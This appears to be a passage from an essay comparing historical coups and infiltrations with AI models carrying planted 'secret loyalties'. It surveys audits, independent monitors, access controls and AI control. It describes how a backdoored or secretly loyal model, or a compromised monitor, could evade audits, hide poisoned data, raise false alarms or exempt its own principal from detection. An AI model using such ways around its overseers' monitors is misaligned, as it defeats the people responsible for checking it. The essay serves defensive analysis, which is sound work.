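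A model with no secret loyalty might also test positive, helping someone who claims to be a head of state because it defers to authority or takes the exchange for a game. The auditors should compare its response with the one it gives when they pose as someone else equally powerful.

Auditors cannot expose every secretly loyal model by impersonating its principal. If the principal identifies himself with a long random password, no auditor will guess it. Some models do not need to recognise anyone. The ones in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* served a politician without ever hearing from him. Impersonation is best suited to a model that follows its principal's changing wishes, which researchers have not yet managed to build.

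### Inspectors who serve the other side

A hidden loyalist among the inspectors can conceal a real threat or report a false one. The Iranian policeman who screened recruits could protect his Tudeh comrades by not reporting them. The Turkish police and prosecutors behind Sledgehammer, if Rodrik is right about them, did more harm by making false accusations.

A compromised monitoring model might let poisoned training data through, or it might raise false alarms about a clean model until the company replaced it. In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues add that the safety filter backdoored with 32 poisoned examples became only slightly easier to defeat in other respects, so testers using the usual attacks could miss the change.

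*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how far AI systems already inspect one another. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about 0.0001 per cent of what the company's AI agents do. Automated filters choose most of what people read. This uses the readers' time well if the filters are trustworthy, but a corrupted filter could control what the company's investigators see. AI agents also produce much of the data for testing other models and summarise the results.

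A second monitor helps only if it is independent. If two monitors each miss one poisoned file in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one in a hundred will get past both. If both derive from the same compromised model, the second adds nothing. Kwon and colleagues therefore advise governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. In Kayseri, the investigators who caught the soldier with the forged documents worked for the military rather than the police, which the movement had infiltrated. A court later convicted their prosecutor, so independence at one level was not enough.

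A company could also test its monitor by sending it poisoned files or secretly loyal models without warning. This would expose a careless monitor, but it might not expose one with a secret loyalty. Such a monitor could report every loyalist except those serving its own principal, so the test would catch it only if the company included that principal, either by luck or by working through a long list.

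### Keeping loyalists out of dangerous posts

The shah personally vetted important commanders, which kept the Tudeh away from the tanks around Tehran but not out of the army. Vetting worked much worse in Turkey, if the Gülen movement did have the entrance examination papers. Vetting works best when it is concentrated on a few important positions and the people doing it have not been corrupted.

For a model, the main concern is the training process. *AI Integrity* recommends strict access controls and programmes to detect insider threats. The LessWrong essay proposes that several people approve each change, and that companies use cryptographic checks to confirm that nobody has secretly edited a model's constitution. Kwon and colleagues want "zero-trust" rules, under which a system checks every request no matter who makes it, to apply even to executives. Forethought also asks for security that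 holds against senior executives, but admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power. Government oversight and contract terms enforced by technical means would be harder for such a leader to remove alone. Access rules don't cover the public web, so companies still have to check the data they collect from it.

Armies also rotate officers, partly to stop them from building a personal following. The cases offer little evidence that this prevents conspiracies. Riot duty in Mansura let Mohieldin and Ukasha discover each other's views, and the prospect of removal helped determine the timing of the coup in Cairo and the attempted coup in Ankara. A company can rotate models by replacing them often, but this is no protection if the old model helps train the new one. The new model's training data would have to come from sources the old model could not influence.

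Rulers have long maintained separate armed services so that no single commander can take the capital. In July 2016 Turkey's police special forces and intelligence service opposed the plotters, who attacked both from the air. But a rival force may take the wrong side. In Iran the Imperial Guard delivered the decree dismissing Mosaddegh, and in Cairo the police were obeying the Free Officers by the morning after their coup.

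Forethought recommends an equivalent for AI, with governments buying military systems from several suppliers and letting no one person direct enough of them to stage a coup. Kwon and colleagues also advise governments to buy from several suppliers. But with five equal suppliers, a single compromised one would control a fifth of the systems, twice the share in Davidson's illustration of a coup. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a government only if the remaining systems can detect an illegal order and resist it.

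Penalties can deter people, which gives defenders another advantage they lack against accidental misalignment. An engineer with a career and a family has a lot to lose if auditors are likely to catch him. A man who expects to run the country has less reason to worry, since success would protect him from punishment for a long time. Bashir seized power in 1989 and took responsibility for the coup in court in 2022. Penalties should therefore work better on a leader's accomplices than on the leader himself, but he needs fewer accomplices if AI systems do the work. Harsh penalties combined with inaccurate tests would also drive away honest staff, a problem the National Research Council committee saw in polygraph screening.

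AI control is a last line of defence in case a secretly loyal model gets through all of this. The company monitors the model while it works and blocks harmful actions. Kwon and colleagues think that robust monitoring can confine such a model to subtle, low-stakes actions. On the afternoon of the Turkish coup attempt, General Akar ordered the closure of the country's airspace, and the plotters flew anyway. Software can enforce such an order better than Akar could, because a model without access to a system cannot use it.

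### What companies and governments were doing by late 2026

There is little public evidence that anyone has adopted these measures specifically against secret loyalties. *AI Integrity*, published in June 2026, describes all four of its approaches (secure infrastructure, data audits, model audits and AI control) as significantly underdeveloped. The research organisation RAND had already published a framework for protecting models from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for protecting them from tampering. They proposed that American intelligence agencies test AI companies' security, that private specialists try to poison the companies' models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary security standards. They also proposed a centre where companies and security agencies could share warnings. Banerjee has written separately that he is not confident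 the companies have the necessary monitoring and logging.

The companies monitor their AI agents, and Anthropic's monitoring raises 100,000 flags a week, but the main aim is to catch harmful behaviour of any kind. It is unclear how well their tests would work on a model trained to deceive them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

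People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they include chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. This guards against a model that has gone wrong by accident, but it protects less against a chief executive who is himself the model's principal, unless the others can overrule him.

Governments know little about how much of their research AI companies have handed over to AI agents. The companies disclose this voluntarily, occasionally and by their own measures. Pistillo and colleagues propose that an American standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, draw up a minimum standard for these reports. They are mainly concerned with misalignment that nobody planted, but an inspector looking for a secret loyalty would also need to know which decisions people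 still make.

They write that AI companies expect to complete the handover between 2027 and 2028, after which AI agents would develop their successors without human direction or review. Unlike the Turkish major, no employee would then know enough about a plot to report it.
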